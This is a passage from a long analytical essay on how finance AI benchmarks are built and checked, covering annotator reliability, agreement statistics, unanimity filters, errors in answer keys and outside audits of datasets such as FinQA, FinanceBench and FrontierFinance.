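| FrontierFinance | 25 | 1 banker and 1 data specialist | A team of unstated size | Number and background of reviewers |

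A small group of writers can keep its items consistent and spend a long time on each, but its blind spots affect the whole set. A larger group brings in more kinds of tasks. BigFinanceBench's writers each produced about 18 items on average, so none needed to supply a large share.

A benchmark with many question writers can still cover finance narrowly if they all work in the same part of it. BigFinanceBench draws mostly on investment banking and private equity, and its questions mainly concern US-listed companies. BankerToolBench also centres on the US. Neither is designed to test the work of insurance actuaries, tax advisers or bank loan officers, so a high score on either is poor evidence that a model can do that work.

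### Realism against a single answer

To give the Udemy question one checkable answer, its writer left out judgments that would take up much of a working analyst's time, such as whether retention is likely to reach 97% and how much business new customers will bring. The question fixes both in advance, leaving only the task of finding two figures and doing simple arithmetic.

Vals AI takes a different approach to assumptions. Its questions must require knowledge of industry conventions that they do not spell out. This is closer to real work, since a manager rarely lists every convention. But each question must also have a single correct answer, with no room for competing interpretations. These two criteria conflict when the industry has several conventions, as it often does.

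One published question that shows the difficulty is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premium income on care, depending on the type of plan. In a response that passed every check, a model calculated that the company as a whole had spent 86.2% and 91.9%, and concluded that it owed nothing in either year. But the response also included two facts that could reasonably lead an expert to answer yes: the rule applies to individual plans, and Centene had recorded liabilities of $238 million and $294 million under it at the end of those years.

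BankerToolBench leaves more choices to the agent, which selects the method, the comparable companies and the assumptions, as a banker would. The rubrics used to grade those choices average 150 criteria per task, some of which are matters of house style. In one task, an agent lost a point for using Netflix's red in a slide deck because the rubric required a standard blue palette. A bank may care a good deal about its palette, but another bank would use a different one.

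### The makers' commercial interests

Most of these benchmarks come from companies that sell products. In its announcement of BigFinanceBench, Rogo says the questions cover its customers' work, argues from the results that firms should use different models for different tasks, and invites readers to request a product demonstration. The advice to use several models may be sound, but it benefits a company that sells finance tools, as Rogo does, more than one that sells a single model.

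Rogo also holds the 878 unreleased questions, and Wang and colleagues refer to the accepted items as a "training pool". They don't say that Rogo trains its product on them. If Rogo published a high score for its own agent on this benchmark, outsiders couldn't tell how much the company had learned from the questions. The difficulty rule currently works against Rogo's agent, because every item is one that an earlier version of the agent got wrong.

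Vals AI has a commercial interest in evaluation itself. It offers 450 of its 927 questions for licence, and the venture capital firm a16z announced an investment in the company in *Investing in Vals*. A benchmark that models had already mastered would be worth little to a licensee, so Vals AI has a reason to keep the questions hard. The Decoder reported that a "global systemically important bank" helped to develop the first version. Bigeard and colleagues thank several individuals in their acknowledgements but name no bank, so readers can't tell whether the bank's preferences influenced the questions.

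Handshake AI has a stake in showing that work by its network of professionals is useful to AI developers. Lau and colleagues found that training small models on 80 of the tasks raised their scores on the other 20, although the paper asks developers not to train on the benchmark. S&P Global, which employs several of FrontierFinance's authors, sells financial data and software.

These interests are more likely to influence the choice of tasks and the presentation of results than the accuracy of a particular answer. Publishing the questions is the best protection, because outsiders can then examine them. Handshake AI has released its benchmark openly, while Rogo has released 50 of its 928 items. Withholding the rest helps keep them out of training data, but readers then have to trust Rogo's own review for about 95% of the set.

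## How graduate annotators judge alignment and answerability

The bankers behind BankerToolBench spent about 57 hours on each task. That is impractical for tens of thousands of items, so the makers of large datasets often have a language model write the questions and ask people, who may be finance students, to check some of them. These annotators have a narrower job than expert reviewers. They judge *alignment*, which is whether a question matches its image or document and whether that material supports the reference answer. They also judge *answerability*, which is whether someone could answer the question from the material supplied.

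In *FinLMM-R1*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of this kind, with 89,378 items from 23,397 reports on Chinese listed companies. They trained a model on 40,000 of these and made a 3,823-item test set from the 2023 reports.

### From report text to matched image

A report may discuss a chart on one page and print it on another, so a program can't simply pair each chart with the nearest paragraph. Lan and colleagues therefore separated the writing of questions from the matching of images:

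1. A program extracted the text and images from each PDF. The team discarded the report if the program recovered less than 70% of its charts.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, read only the text. It looked for passages that describe a chart and wrote multiple-choice questions about them, each with five options, a reference answer and a short explanation.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can read images, compared each question with the images in the same report. The team kept a question only if it had one clear match.
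4. The same small model answered each question three times, using the matched image. If it gave three different answers, three finance graduate students reviewed the item.

DeepSeek-V3 did not receive the charts, so its answers depend on the report's written descriptions of them. Matching questions to images is also difficult because the wrong images come from the same report as the right one. A question about revenue growth could plausibly go with a table of either annual or quarterly results for the same company.

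One published item asks for the year-over-year growth in a company's most recent quarterly revenue. The table lists ten quarters, ending with the third quarter of 2022, and gives growth of 9.18% for that quarter, which is the reference answer. The image contains all the information needed to answer the question, but tables like this are easy to misread. In their commentary on the item, Lan and colleagues say that a rival model's wrong answer, 22.39%, is the highest figure in the growth column and belongs to the second quarter of 2022. The table gives 7.29% for that quarter and doesn't contain 22.39%.

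### The annotators' instructions

Each annotator saw the image, the question with its five options, and the reference answer. The instructions set three tasks:

- *Assess answerability:* decide whether a person could reasonably answer the question using only what the image shows.
- *Evaluate alignment:* check that the question is relevant to the image and that the image supports the reference answer.
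- *Decide on retention:* keep or discard the item, discarding it if the question is irrelevant, ambiguous or lacks enough support in the image.

An item can pass one of the first two checks and fail the other. If the Wildcat Fund table were missing its standard deviations, the question would still be relevant to the image, but nobody could calculate the Sharpe ratio. If the table were complete but the answer key listed the wrong option, the question would be answerable, but the image wouldn't support the reference answer. Lan and colleagues report only how many items passed overall, so their figures don't show which kind of fault was more common.

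Annotators need to see the reference answer to judge whether the image supports it, and seeing it saves them time. But confirming an answer takes less care than working one out. Another published item asks by what percentage a company's net profit rose when it went from 313 million to 557 million yuan. The reference answer is 78.0%, and 75% is also an option. A quick estimate of "about three-quarters" fits both, so a hurried annotator might also have approved 75% if it had been the reference answer.

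### The ban on outside knowledge

The instructions also tell annotators not to use outside knowledge, or any financial expertise beyond what they can observe in the image. Otherwise, a finance student who already knows an answer may not notice that the image doesn't contain it.

Taken literally, though, the ban would exclude many good finance questions. It would exclude the Wildcat Fund item, because the table gives the figures but not the formula for the Sharpe ratio. The ban also conflicts with one of the dataset's categories. About a fifth of the items (18,565) are labelled "financial knowledge", and one of these is a question about what PCR represents in the options market. PCR is the put–call ratio, usually the number of put options traded divided by the number of calls, and the reference answer is "Trading Volume Ratio". Lan and colleagues write that answering correctly "requires financial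 domain knowledge", which the annotators were supposed to set aside.

The item's title is "Stock Options Volume PCR". If those words also appear on the chart, an annotator could match "volume" to the right option without knowing what the ratio measures. This would satisfy the instructions, but the item would then test reading rather than knowledge of the ratio.

A model may also be able to answer such a question without the image. The annotators had to check that the image supports the answer, but this doesn't establish that a solver needs it. Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 62% on the test set's knowledge questions and between 33% and 42% on the other three categories. This gap would be expected if many of the knowledge questions can be answered from memory, though they may just be easier. Running the test again without the images would help settle this.

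### A sample of 384 items

After the matching step, Lan and colleagues drew 100 reports at random, containing 384 items. Three finance graduates judged 358 of the items (93%) to be aligned and answerable. If the items were independent, the true share at that stage would probably be between 91% and 96%. The real range is somewhat wider because each report supplied about four items, and a badly extracted document could spoil several at once.

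A 7% fault rate is good for an automatic process, but it would mean about 6,000 faulty items in a collection of 90,000. The team noticed that the small model tended to give uncertain answers to faulty items, and this is why it used three different answers as a warning sign. (The paper's introduction describes the step differently, as three models failing to answer.)

This filter misses many faulty items, even in theory. Suppose an item is unanswerable and the model guesses at random among five options. The second guess differs from the first with probability 4/5, and the third differs from both with probability 3/5. The chance of three different answers is therefore

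4/5 × 3/5 = 12/25 = 48%

More than half of such items would escape review. Random guessing is also the best case for the filter if the three tries are independent, because a model that favours one option repeats answers more often. If it chose one option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, it would give three different answers only 24% of the time.

The small model probably repeated some of its wrong answers. It scored 45% on the finished test set, yet the team reviewed just over 6,500 items, about 7% of the dataset. A model that is often wrong but seldom gives three different answers must often make the same mistake twice. The model had also chosen the matching images itself. If it chose the wrong table, it could then read the same wrong number from it three times.

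If the sample's fault rate holds for the whole collection, at least 3,000 faulty items, roughly 3.5% of the dataset, probably remained after this step. Probably a little under half of them were among the 40,000 items used for training, where they do less harm than in a test. Three graduate students assessed alignment and answerability separately for the test set. Lan and colleagues don't report how many items those students rejected or whether all three had to approve an item.

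### Requiring all three annotators to agree

Each of the 6,500 doubtful items stayed only if all three annotators judged it aligned and answerable. The effect of this rule depends on how often annotators accept bad items and reject good ones. If each annotator independently accepted 20% of bad items and rejected 5% of good ones, the rule would keep 0.8% of the bad items and remove about 14% of the good ones.

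| Rule for keeping an item | Bad items kept | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 20% | 5% |
| At least two of three approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three approve | 0.8% | 14.3% |

The figures in the last row are 0.2³ and 1 − 0.95³. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all the bad items, but also about one good item in seven. That loss is reasonable when a model can easily write more questions, but it would be too high for a set like LivePro, which had only 34 distinct questions from a few experts.

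The 5% rate is only an illustration, and the true rate was probably lower for ordinary items. If all three annotators had to approve each of the 358 items that passed in the sample, each annotator wrongly rejected at most about 2.3%, assuming their errors were independent. The rate may have been higher for doubtful items, which are harder to judge. Difficult questions were also more likely to be wrongly rejected, since a question with several steps gives each annotator more chances to make a mistake.

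The 0.8% figure assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator misses 20% of bad items, but half of those misses are items that would fool anyone, for example because the reference answer looks right at a glance. All three annotators would then approve those items, and the share of bad items that pass would rise from 0.8% to about 10%. Adding a fourth annotator with the same training and instructions would hardly reduce it.

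The FinLMM-R1 annotators had similar backgrounds, followed the same instructions and saw the same reference answers, so they probably shared some blind spots. They also had a large workload, nearly 180 hours each if the same three people did all the checking and spent one minute on each item.

### Cohen's kappa

Lan and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. Many other teams do, and the simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same judgement. This can be misleading when one judgement is much more common than the other. For example, two people who each approve 93% of items at random will agree on about 87% of them.

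Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If the two people above agreed on 93% of items, and chance alone would produce 87% agreement, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or only about 0.46.

For FAMMA-Basic, Xue and colleagues had two annotators label every question independently and a third settle disagreements. They report that the first two agreed on roughly 80% of the items, with a kappa of 0.78. They give these figures when describing the difficulty labels, but the figures are inconsistent with each other if they refer to difficulty alone.

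The table below was calculated from FAMMA's published counts and does not appear in the paper. The calculation assumes that agreement was exactly 80% and that both annotators used each label as often as it occurs in the final dataset. The third row also assumes that difficulty is unrelated to subfield.

| What the annotators had to agree on | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (3 levels) | 34.6% | 0.69 |
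| Subfield (8 options) | 18.2% | 0.76 |
| Difficulty and subfield together (24 combinations) | 6.3% | 0.79 |

For difficulty, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of easy, medium and hard questions (35.7%, 24.3% and 40.0%). To reach a kappa of 0.78 on difficulty alone, the annotators would have had to agree on about 86% of the questions.

The joint label fits best, so the 80% may be the share of questions on which both labels matched. If so, the kappa somewhat overstates how well the annotators' judgements agreed, because they took the subfield from the source whenever the source stated it. Two people copying the same chapter heading will agree without exercising any judgement.

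Xue and colleagues may instead have used a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring levels, such as easy and medium, as less serious than one between easy and hard. If confusing neighbouring levels counts as half a disagreement and the annotators never confused easy with hard, the weighted kappa for difficulty is also 0.79. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

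In either case, the kappa measures agreement on labels. Two annotators can agree that a question is hard and about derivatives even if its reference answer is wrong. The kappa is therefore evidence that the breakdowns of FAMMA scores by difficulty and subfield are fairly consistent, but it doesn't measure whether the answer key is correct.

### Other agreement figures

Researchers use several other agreement measures, and their values are not interchangeable. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of kappa to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can handle missing labels.

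*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.937 for 210 questions based on China's CPA exam. Three annotators (an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor) each wrote one question per concept for 70 accounting and finance concepts. The alpha measures agreement on which concept each question belongs to, and a high value is expected because the annotators wrote each question with a particular concept in mind. Like FAMMA's kappa, it does not measure whether the answers are correct.

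A smaller check in the same paper shows how much the agreement figure depends on the measure. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, got all six questions on two of the concepts wrong. Kuang and colleagues asked five auditing experts to name the concept behind each of these questions. Four gave the expected label every time, and the fifth differed on two questions. The paper reports an agreement of 0.80, which is probably the share of experts who gave every expected label. Counting individual labels gives 93% (28 of 30), comparing the experts in pairs gives 87%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.76.

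The experts' labels support the claim that the questions test those two concepts, but they don't show that the answer key is correct. When a strong model misses every question on a topic, errors in the key may be part of the reason.

The agreement reported in *MultiFinBen* is closer to a judgement of the answers themselves. For its two sets of questions that combine company reports with news in five languages, one expert wrote each answer and two others scored it for relevance, from 1 to 4, and factual consistency, from 1 to 3. Agreement averaged 89% for one set and 91% for the other. These percentages measure how close the two scores were and are not corrected for chance, so they can be high even when the reviewers' scores are unrelated. If two reviewers each independently gave 4 out of 4 to a random 90% of answers and 3 to the rest, their scores would be 94% in agreement, measured against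 the three-point range of the scale.

### XFinBench: ratings with the original answers in view

Unlike FinLMM-R1's annotators, who made yes-or-no decisions, XFinBench's evaluators rated every item from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether the question was complete and whether the answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues gave this task to three finance master's students who had taken the relevant courses. The students rated the textbook questions after GPT-4o had rewritten them, and could see the original question and its answer.

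An average rating of at least 4 counted as good, and 98.0% of items reached it for correctness. For completeness, the paper's text gives 96.8%, while its detailed table appears to give 97.7%. Averaging is more lenient than requiring a unanimous vote, because an item rated 5, 5 and 2 still averages 4 even though one of the three evaluators found something seriously wrong.

Seeing the original problem makes it easier for an evaluator to check whether GPT-4o copied an answer correctly, but harder to notice missing information. For example, XFinBench's $0.49 item doesn't mention the put option that its answer seems to depend on. An evaluator who had just read the full textbook problem would know about the put and could easily overlook its absence from the new version, while someone who saw only the new version would be unable to solve it.

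To measure human performance, Zhang and colleagues also had three other people with finance master's degrees answer 1,000 of the questions without seeing the answers or the books. Of their answers, 79.8% matched the key. They had five or ten minutes per question and no financial calculator, so many of the mismatches were probably their own mistakes. Some may instead be due to faulty questions, and checking the questions that all three experts missed would be a good way to find them.

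### FAITH: expert labels on real filings

Neither of these checks measures how often annotators miss a bad item, because neither had a more reliable judgement to compare the annotators' decisions with. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with language models as the annotators. It hides one number at a time in sentences from the annual reports of large US companies and asks models to restore it from the report's tables and nearby text. A hidden number is answerable if a reader can infer it from that material.

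In a pilot study, at least two financial experts judged whether each of 1,124 hidden numbers was answerable, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.905. The experts found only 300 of the numbers answerable, so nearly three-quarters of the figures that managers mentioned when discussing their results could not be worked out from the tables and text supplied. Any method that starts from a report's prose, as FinLMM-R1's does, therefore risks producing unanswerable questions, although DeepSeek-V3 at least looked for passages about charts.

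The FAITH team then gave the same task to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models labeled 287 of the numbers answerable, and the experts agreed on 276 of them, or 96%. Based on this result, the team used unanimous labels from the three models to build the main dataset of 2,406 numbers.

The remaining 11 show that a unanimity rule misses errors the models share. On average, each model wrongly approved about 10% of the 824 unanswerable numbers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have approved the same unanswerable number less than once in the whole pilot, but they did so 11 times. The experts may have been wrong about a few of these. If the main dataset has the same fault rate as the pilot, it contains about 90 unanswerable numbers.

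The rule also removed 24 of the 300 answerable numbers, and the FAITH team acknowledges that it may exclude the hardest cases. The data fit this concern, since numbers that need three or more different measures, or several steps of calculation, made up 2.7% of the answerable ones in the pilot and only 0.4% of the main dataset. The comparison is rough because experts sorted the pilot numbers by type, while models sorted those in the main dataset.

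### How much inference counts as answerable

One of FAITH's examples would probably fail under FinLMM-R1's ban on outside knowledge. A property fund bought a 90% interest in a venture, which in turn bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The hidden number is what the fund paid for its interest, $20.2 million. A table gives an ownership share of 18.1% and the matching share of the mortgage, $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer in three steps:

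1. Whole mortgage: 7.2 / 0.181 = $39.7 million
2. Purchase price less the mortgage: 62.1 − 39.7 = $22.4 million
3. The fund's 90%: 22.4 × 0.9 = $20.2 million

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the full price. The correct method depends on knowing that a buyer who borrows part of the price puts in only the rest, which the table doesn't explain.

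The division in the example's first step gives 39.78, and without Gemini's rounding the final answer is $20.1 million. Because the inputs are also rounded, the true amount could be anywhere from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million. FAITH's grading rule compares two numbers at the precision of the less precise one, so it would mark $20.1 million wrong. A reader can infer the approximate amount from the table, but not the exact figure the benchmark requires.

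### Automatic answerability scoring

Some teams also have a model score answerability before people see the questions. *Query Generation Pipeline with Enhanced Answerability Assessment for Financial Information Retrieval* (Kim, Yoo and Kwak, 2025) describes this step for KoBankIR, which tests whether search systems can find the right passages in a Korean bank's product documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and a smaller model reasoned about each one step by step before scoring it.

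On an existing set of questions with human ratings, the scores correlated with those ratings at 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best earlier method had reached 0.36. With a smaller version of the same scoring model, the correlation was only 0.30, so the reasoning steps are not enough without a capable model. The correlation was higher on the Korean questions, at 0.78. However, the researchers rated those questions themselves and deliberately chose equal numbers from four score bands. This usually produces a higher correlation than an ordinary mix because the sample includes more very good and very bad questions.

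For a filter, the number of bad questions that get through matters more than correlation. Kim and colleagues report that only 6 of 450 questions, or 1.3%, received a high score from the model and a low one from people. But that percentage is a share of all the questions, including the good ones. If 50 of the 450 were poor, the model would have overrated 12% of the poor ones.

Banking professionals with at least two years' experience then reviewed the questions that scored above 4, with one reviewer for each question. This is cheaper than using three reviewers, but agreement between reviewers can't be measured, and one person's mistake is enough to let a bad question through.

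The team also used the scores to check whether a question needed all its documents. It kept a multi-document question only if the answerability score was higher with all the passages together than with any single one, which removed a substantial number of questions. Comparing scores with and without the chart could similarly show which of FinLMM-R1's items need their image.

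## Checking that the reference answer is right

An item can match its image, contain everything a solver needs and still have a wrong reference answer. Reviewers commonly check the answer in one of two ways. They either read the question together with its reference answer and approve it, or solve the question without seeing the answer and then compare the results.

A reviewer who reads and approves the writer's answer can catch visible faults such as a misplaced decimal point, but tends to follow the writer's reasoning. For the Wildcat Fund item, the reviewer can confirm that (18 − 7)/25 = 0.44 without opening the table. If the writer had mistakenly copied the standard deviation, 25, from the market portfolio's figures, the arithmetic would still be correct but the answer would be wrong. A reviewer who solves the question without seeing the writer's answer has to find the standard deviation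 in the table and would probably get a different result.

Blind solving takes longer, and when the solver's answer differs from the key, someone also has to find out which is wrong.

### Professionals and crowd workers on FinQA

Blind solving only works if the solvers are good. Eleven finance professionals wrote FinQA's questions, and Chen and colleagues then hired two more to answer a random sample of 200. Their answers matched the reference answers on 92.25% and 90.06% of the questions, an average of about 91%.

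Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money, answered the same sample. They had to be in the US and have a good record on at least 3,000 earlier tasks, but they needed no background in finance. They earned $2 per question, the same as the professionals. Their average score was 51%, and two workers who answered the same question agreed only about 60% of the time.

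Suppose 5 of every 100 reference answers are wrong, and no solver ever gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

| Per 100 questions | Professionals | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the key | 91 | 51 |
| Mismatches because the key is wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Mismatches because the solver is wrong | 4 | 44 |

A team that re-examined the professionals' nine mismatches would find five errors in the answer key. With crowd workers, it would have to re-examine 49 mismatches to find the same five errors.

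The 5% is only an illustration, but judging by FinQA's own figures, it may not be far off. The two professionals agreed with each other on 92.65% of questions. If they answered the same questions, the three rates together imply that both gave answers that differed from the reference answer on at least 5% of the sample. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would happen on less than 1% of questions. Some of those questions were probably hard, but others may have had wrong reference answers. The estimate is rough because the rates aren't multiples of half a percent, as they would be if each professional had answered all 200 questions. Chen and colleagues treat the 91% as an upper bound on human performance, but errors in the reference answers may be part of the reason it isn't higher.

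They also compared the professionals' calculation steps with the steps in the key, and 87% matched. This is a stricter test than comparing final answers, because a wrong method sometimes gives the right number. But it also marks some valid methods as mismatches, since many results can be calculated in more than one way.

### Approval in TAT-QA, blind solving in GPQA

TAT-QA is a set of 16,552 questions about the tables and text in company reports. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *TAT-QA*, focused mainly on choosing good annotators and having others approve their work. They recruited about 30 university students of finance and similar subjects, accepting only candidates who scored at least 95% on a short test. One verifier then checked each question and answer and returned any with mistakes to the writer, and a different verifier inspected and approved the result.

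The five verifiers were two of the best annotators and three graduate students. If they shared the work equally, each carried out about 6,600 inspections in the project's three months, or roughly 100 per working day. That pace is manageable for questions a verifier can settle by finding one cell, such as LinkedIn's 2018 revenue, but it leaves little time for questions with several steps. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many answers the verifiers sent back, so it is hard to tell how much the two rounds achieved. Human experts later scored 90.8 on the finished benchmark, on a measure that gives some credit for partly correct answers. As with FinQA, the missing nine points combine the experts' mistakes with any mistakes in the answer key.

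GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions by Rein and colleagues, is outside finance but a good example of blind solving. Specialists in the question writer's field answered without seeing the reference answer and got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access.

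A plain comparison of answers gives only the 65% figure. It rises to 74% because a mismatch no longer counts against the key once the specialist has seen the writer's reasoning and accepted it. The other 26% remain open to doubt, because the specialists may have missed something without realising it or the key may be wrong. Finance benchmarks could also ask their solvers whether they accept the writer's reasoning, with little extra work.

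### A full audit and a 10% sample

*FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) is a set of questions about companies in the NASDAQ-100 share index. One finance expert reviewed every item in the main test set and judged 401 of 403 reference answers correct. After checks on the wording, the supporting data and the dates, 400 items remained.

This pass rate is very high, but there are several reasons not to treat it as typical of such questions. The team had already removed 47 of the 450 original candidates because they lacked necessary data or repeated another question. The expert could also see the reference answer, and nobody repeated the review. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the rate doesn't apply to their full collection of 1,400 questions. That collection had a lighter screening for serious failures, which led to 42 new answers.

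Many of the questions also call for an opinion. One asks whether Microsoft was overvalued at its prices in the third quarter of 2025, and the reference answer is that it was expensive but "not necessarily overvalued". An expert can approve this as a reasonable view even if other views are also reasonable. A mistake in these answers would have little effect on the published scores, because the language model that grades the responses checks them against the underlying financial data, not the reference answers.

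Other teams check part of a dataset more thoroughly. MultiFinGround, published in October 2026, tests whether models can find the figures for an accounting concept in English, French and Greek annual reports. Its reference answers come from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to numbers in their filings. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, had two financial experts independently review a 10% sample of each task and then settle their disagreements. Before discussion, the experts' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

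The experts corrected 1.3% of the numbers in a task that asks models to pick out financial figures and identify their type, and 2.1% in a task that asks for every figure that belongs to a given concept. Qian and colleagues then compared the scores of eight leading models on the reviewed items before and after the corrections. No score changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The team corrected only labels the experts had reviewed and left the other 90% unchanged. If the sample is representative, about 500 wrong labels remain in the first task. Qian and colleagues say their comparison doesn't establish that the unreviewed labels are correct.

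Small error rates like these can also matter more when whole questions are scored. A question in the second task has about 41 numbered figures, so if 2.1% of all figures have the wrong label, there is nearly one error per question on average. This hardly affects a score that gives credit for each figure found. But the benchmark also reports how often a model selects exactly the right set, and on that measure one wrong label can cause a fully correct answer to be marked wrong.

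### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong. A perfect model gives the right answer to every question, so it disagrees with the key on exactly those items and scores

1 − e

With 12% of the answers wrong, a perfect model scores 88%. For any other model,

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here *a* is the share of sound items that the model answers correctly, and *m* is the share of wrongly keyed items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

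A score above 1 − e is only possible if *m* is greater than zero. If 12% of the key is wrong and a model scores 94%, it must have matched at least half of the wrong answers, because (0.94 − 0.88)/0.12 = 0.5. It may have memorised them or made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, for example by ignoring a mortgage when working out what an investor paid. On multiple-choice questions with no correct option, it could have guessed the listed letter.

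Wrong reference answers can also change a ranking. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong. Model A correctly answers 95% of the items with correct reference answers and never matches a wrong one, so it scores 85.5%. Model B correctly answers only 92% of the items with correct reference answers but matches half of the wrong ones, so it scores 82.8% + 5%, or 87.8%, and ranks higher despite being the weaker model.

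FAMMA-LivePro has only about 34 distinct questions, so one wrong reference answer would limit a perfect model to about 97%. Outsiders can't check for such an error without the answer key.

The same reasoning can put an upper limit on the number of errors in the answer key. If a model scores 95% and there is good reason to think it neither memorised the key nor made the same mistakes, at most 5% of the key can be wrong.

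### When the model scores higher than the annotators

*New Benchmark shows* (2025), a University of St. Gallen news release, reports results from Financial Touchstone. The doctoral student Jan Spörer developed this set of 2,878 questions on company annual reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% correctly, while human annotators answered 82.8% correctly. Since people wrote the reference answers, one might ask whether the model should be correcting them.

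If the answer key had been as unreliable as the annotators' own answers, about 17% of it would have been wrong, and a model could have scored much above 83% only by repeating the key's errors. Gemini scored considerably higher, probably because the final key was more accurate than a typical annotator's answers, although lenient grading could also explain some of the gap.

The 2026 update, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), tested twenty models on 2,967 questions. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 88.4%. Spörer carried over the human figure from 2025 and described it as a best case, because the annotators worked without time pressure and were told to double-check everything.

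The comparison is less favourable to the model than it looks. People had to find the information in the report themselves, and their score includes the times they failed to find it. The models received five passages chosen by a search program, and the 88.4% score excludes the 575 questions for which those passages were insufficient. Claude answered 12% to 13% of those questions correctly. Including them brings its overall score to about 74%, below the human figure.

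The earlier human figure of 82.8% may also be imprecise. To check it, two annotators independently answered 46 questions for the update, and Spörer found the results consistent with that figure. But a result of about 83% on 46 questions is compatible with a true rate of roughly 70% to 90%.

Spörer used models to help correct the reference answers. He ran some of them on all the questions and reviewed every answer that the grading model had marked wrong. He then revised 67 reference answers that turned out to be incomplete and 15 that made claims the report didn't support, together nearly 3% of the set.

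Using models to flag possible errors in the reference answers is sensible here, because a person went back to the report before changing anything. However, the procedure only examines disagreements, so it misses cases where the model makes the same mistake as the reference answer. The corrections also tend to raise the scores of the models used in the review, since each correction starts from a model answer that had been marked wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the answers that matched the key would help estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

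One published example suggests that the review also missed some ordinary faults. The question asks for Unilever's business segments in its 2021 report, and the reference answer lists five areas in which the company planned to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods. Only two of the twenty models matched it. The passages also contained Unilever's three formal reporting segments: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment, and Home Care. Spörer attributes the failures to models confusing the two lists. But most analysts asked for a company's business segments would give the formal ones, so the error is at least as likely to be in the reference answer.

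### Audits of FinanceBench, FinRetrieval and BigFinanceBench

Once an answer key is public, outsiders can check it. The audits below are self-published. Their standards differ considerably, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) describes an automatic check of the 150 public FinanceBench questions. The release contains each reference answer in two files, and the two versions can be compared as numbers for 51 questions. In 15 of these, they differ by a factor of exactly 100. For example, one file might have "1.9%" and the other 0.019.

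1.9% and 0.019 are the same value, and a human grader would accept either, but a program that compares 1.9 with 0.019 would mark a correct response wrong. This would affect 10% of the public questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%. Tesseract Academy also found that the listed page numbers count from zero, so anyone who treats the first page as page 1 will always look at the wrong page.

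The same project tested a simple check for wrong answers: whether the number in a response appears in the source. Checking the cited page caught 57% of the wrong responses, while searching the whole filing caught less than 4%. A typical filing contains about 1,270 different numbers, so a wrong answer will often appear somewhere in it by coincidence. For the same reason, a human reviewer who finds a reference answer somewhere in an annual report has hardly any evidence that it answers the question.

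A former hedge fund analyst who now competes with the companies concerned has examined three newer benchmarks in the Substack newsletter theagenticanalyst. One of them is FinRetrieval, which the data company Daloopa made to test whether agents can look up financial figures. The analyst found that 2.2% of its published answers were wrong, mostly because of copying errors such as transposed digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point.

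A review of BigFinanceBench found problems in 12% of the public questions, none of them typing errors. Some reference answers contradicted their own inputs. One calculation of carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers, gave the managers more than the fund had earned.

Twelve percent of the 50 public questions is six questions. If those 50 are representative of all 928, the true rate of faulty questions could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Even 6% would mean more than 50 faulty questions in the full set.

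The experts who redid each calculation for Wang and colleagues missed these errors. They also had the writer's rubric, which contains the answer, so their review was closer to approval than to blind solving. The entry rule admitted only questions that AI tools had failed, which made the reviewers' job harder by raising the share of wrong answers. If, for example, 3% of the drafts had wrong answers, and the tools failed all of these and 30% of the sound ones, about 9% of the qualifying drafts would have been wrong before review.

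### FrontierFinance

Two unrelated benchmarks published in 2026 are called FrontierFinance. The April *FrontierFinance* is the set of 25 financial modelling tasks. The August *FrontierFinance* comes from Samaya AI, which has its own AI system for investment research, and is the subject of the largest audit.

This benchmark has 220 questions like those investors ask, ranging from how many employees a company has to how biotech companies rank on several measures. Many need a long answer, so each question has a rubric instead of a single reference answer. The rubrics contain 11,543 yes-or-no points, an average of 52 per question, and three language models vote on whether a response satisfies each point.

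Samaya had two panels of finance experts review the questions and rubrics. The first panel, with help from AI agents, removed subjective wording and repetition. The second confirmed that a grader could judge every point objectively against public evidence. This check is useful, but a point that is easy to judge can still be false. The paper does not describe having another analyst answer the questions without seeing the rubric.

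The author of theagenticanalyst read all 220 rubrics, with several further passes by language models. The verdict was that 57 were sound and 163, or 74%, had something wrong with them. Of these, 75 were bad enough that a correct answer would fail. The examples in the article include the following:

- A question asks for the sales volume of the brewer Molson Coors by brand and region. Of the 53 essential data points, 52 are about net sales in money, although the company does publish volumes.
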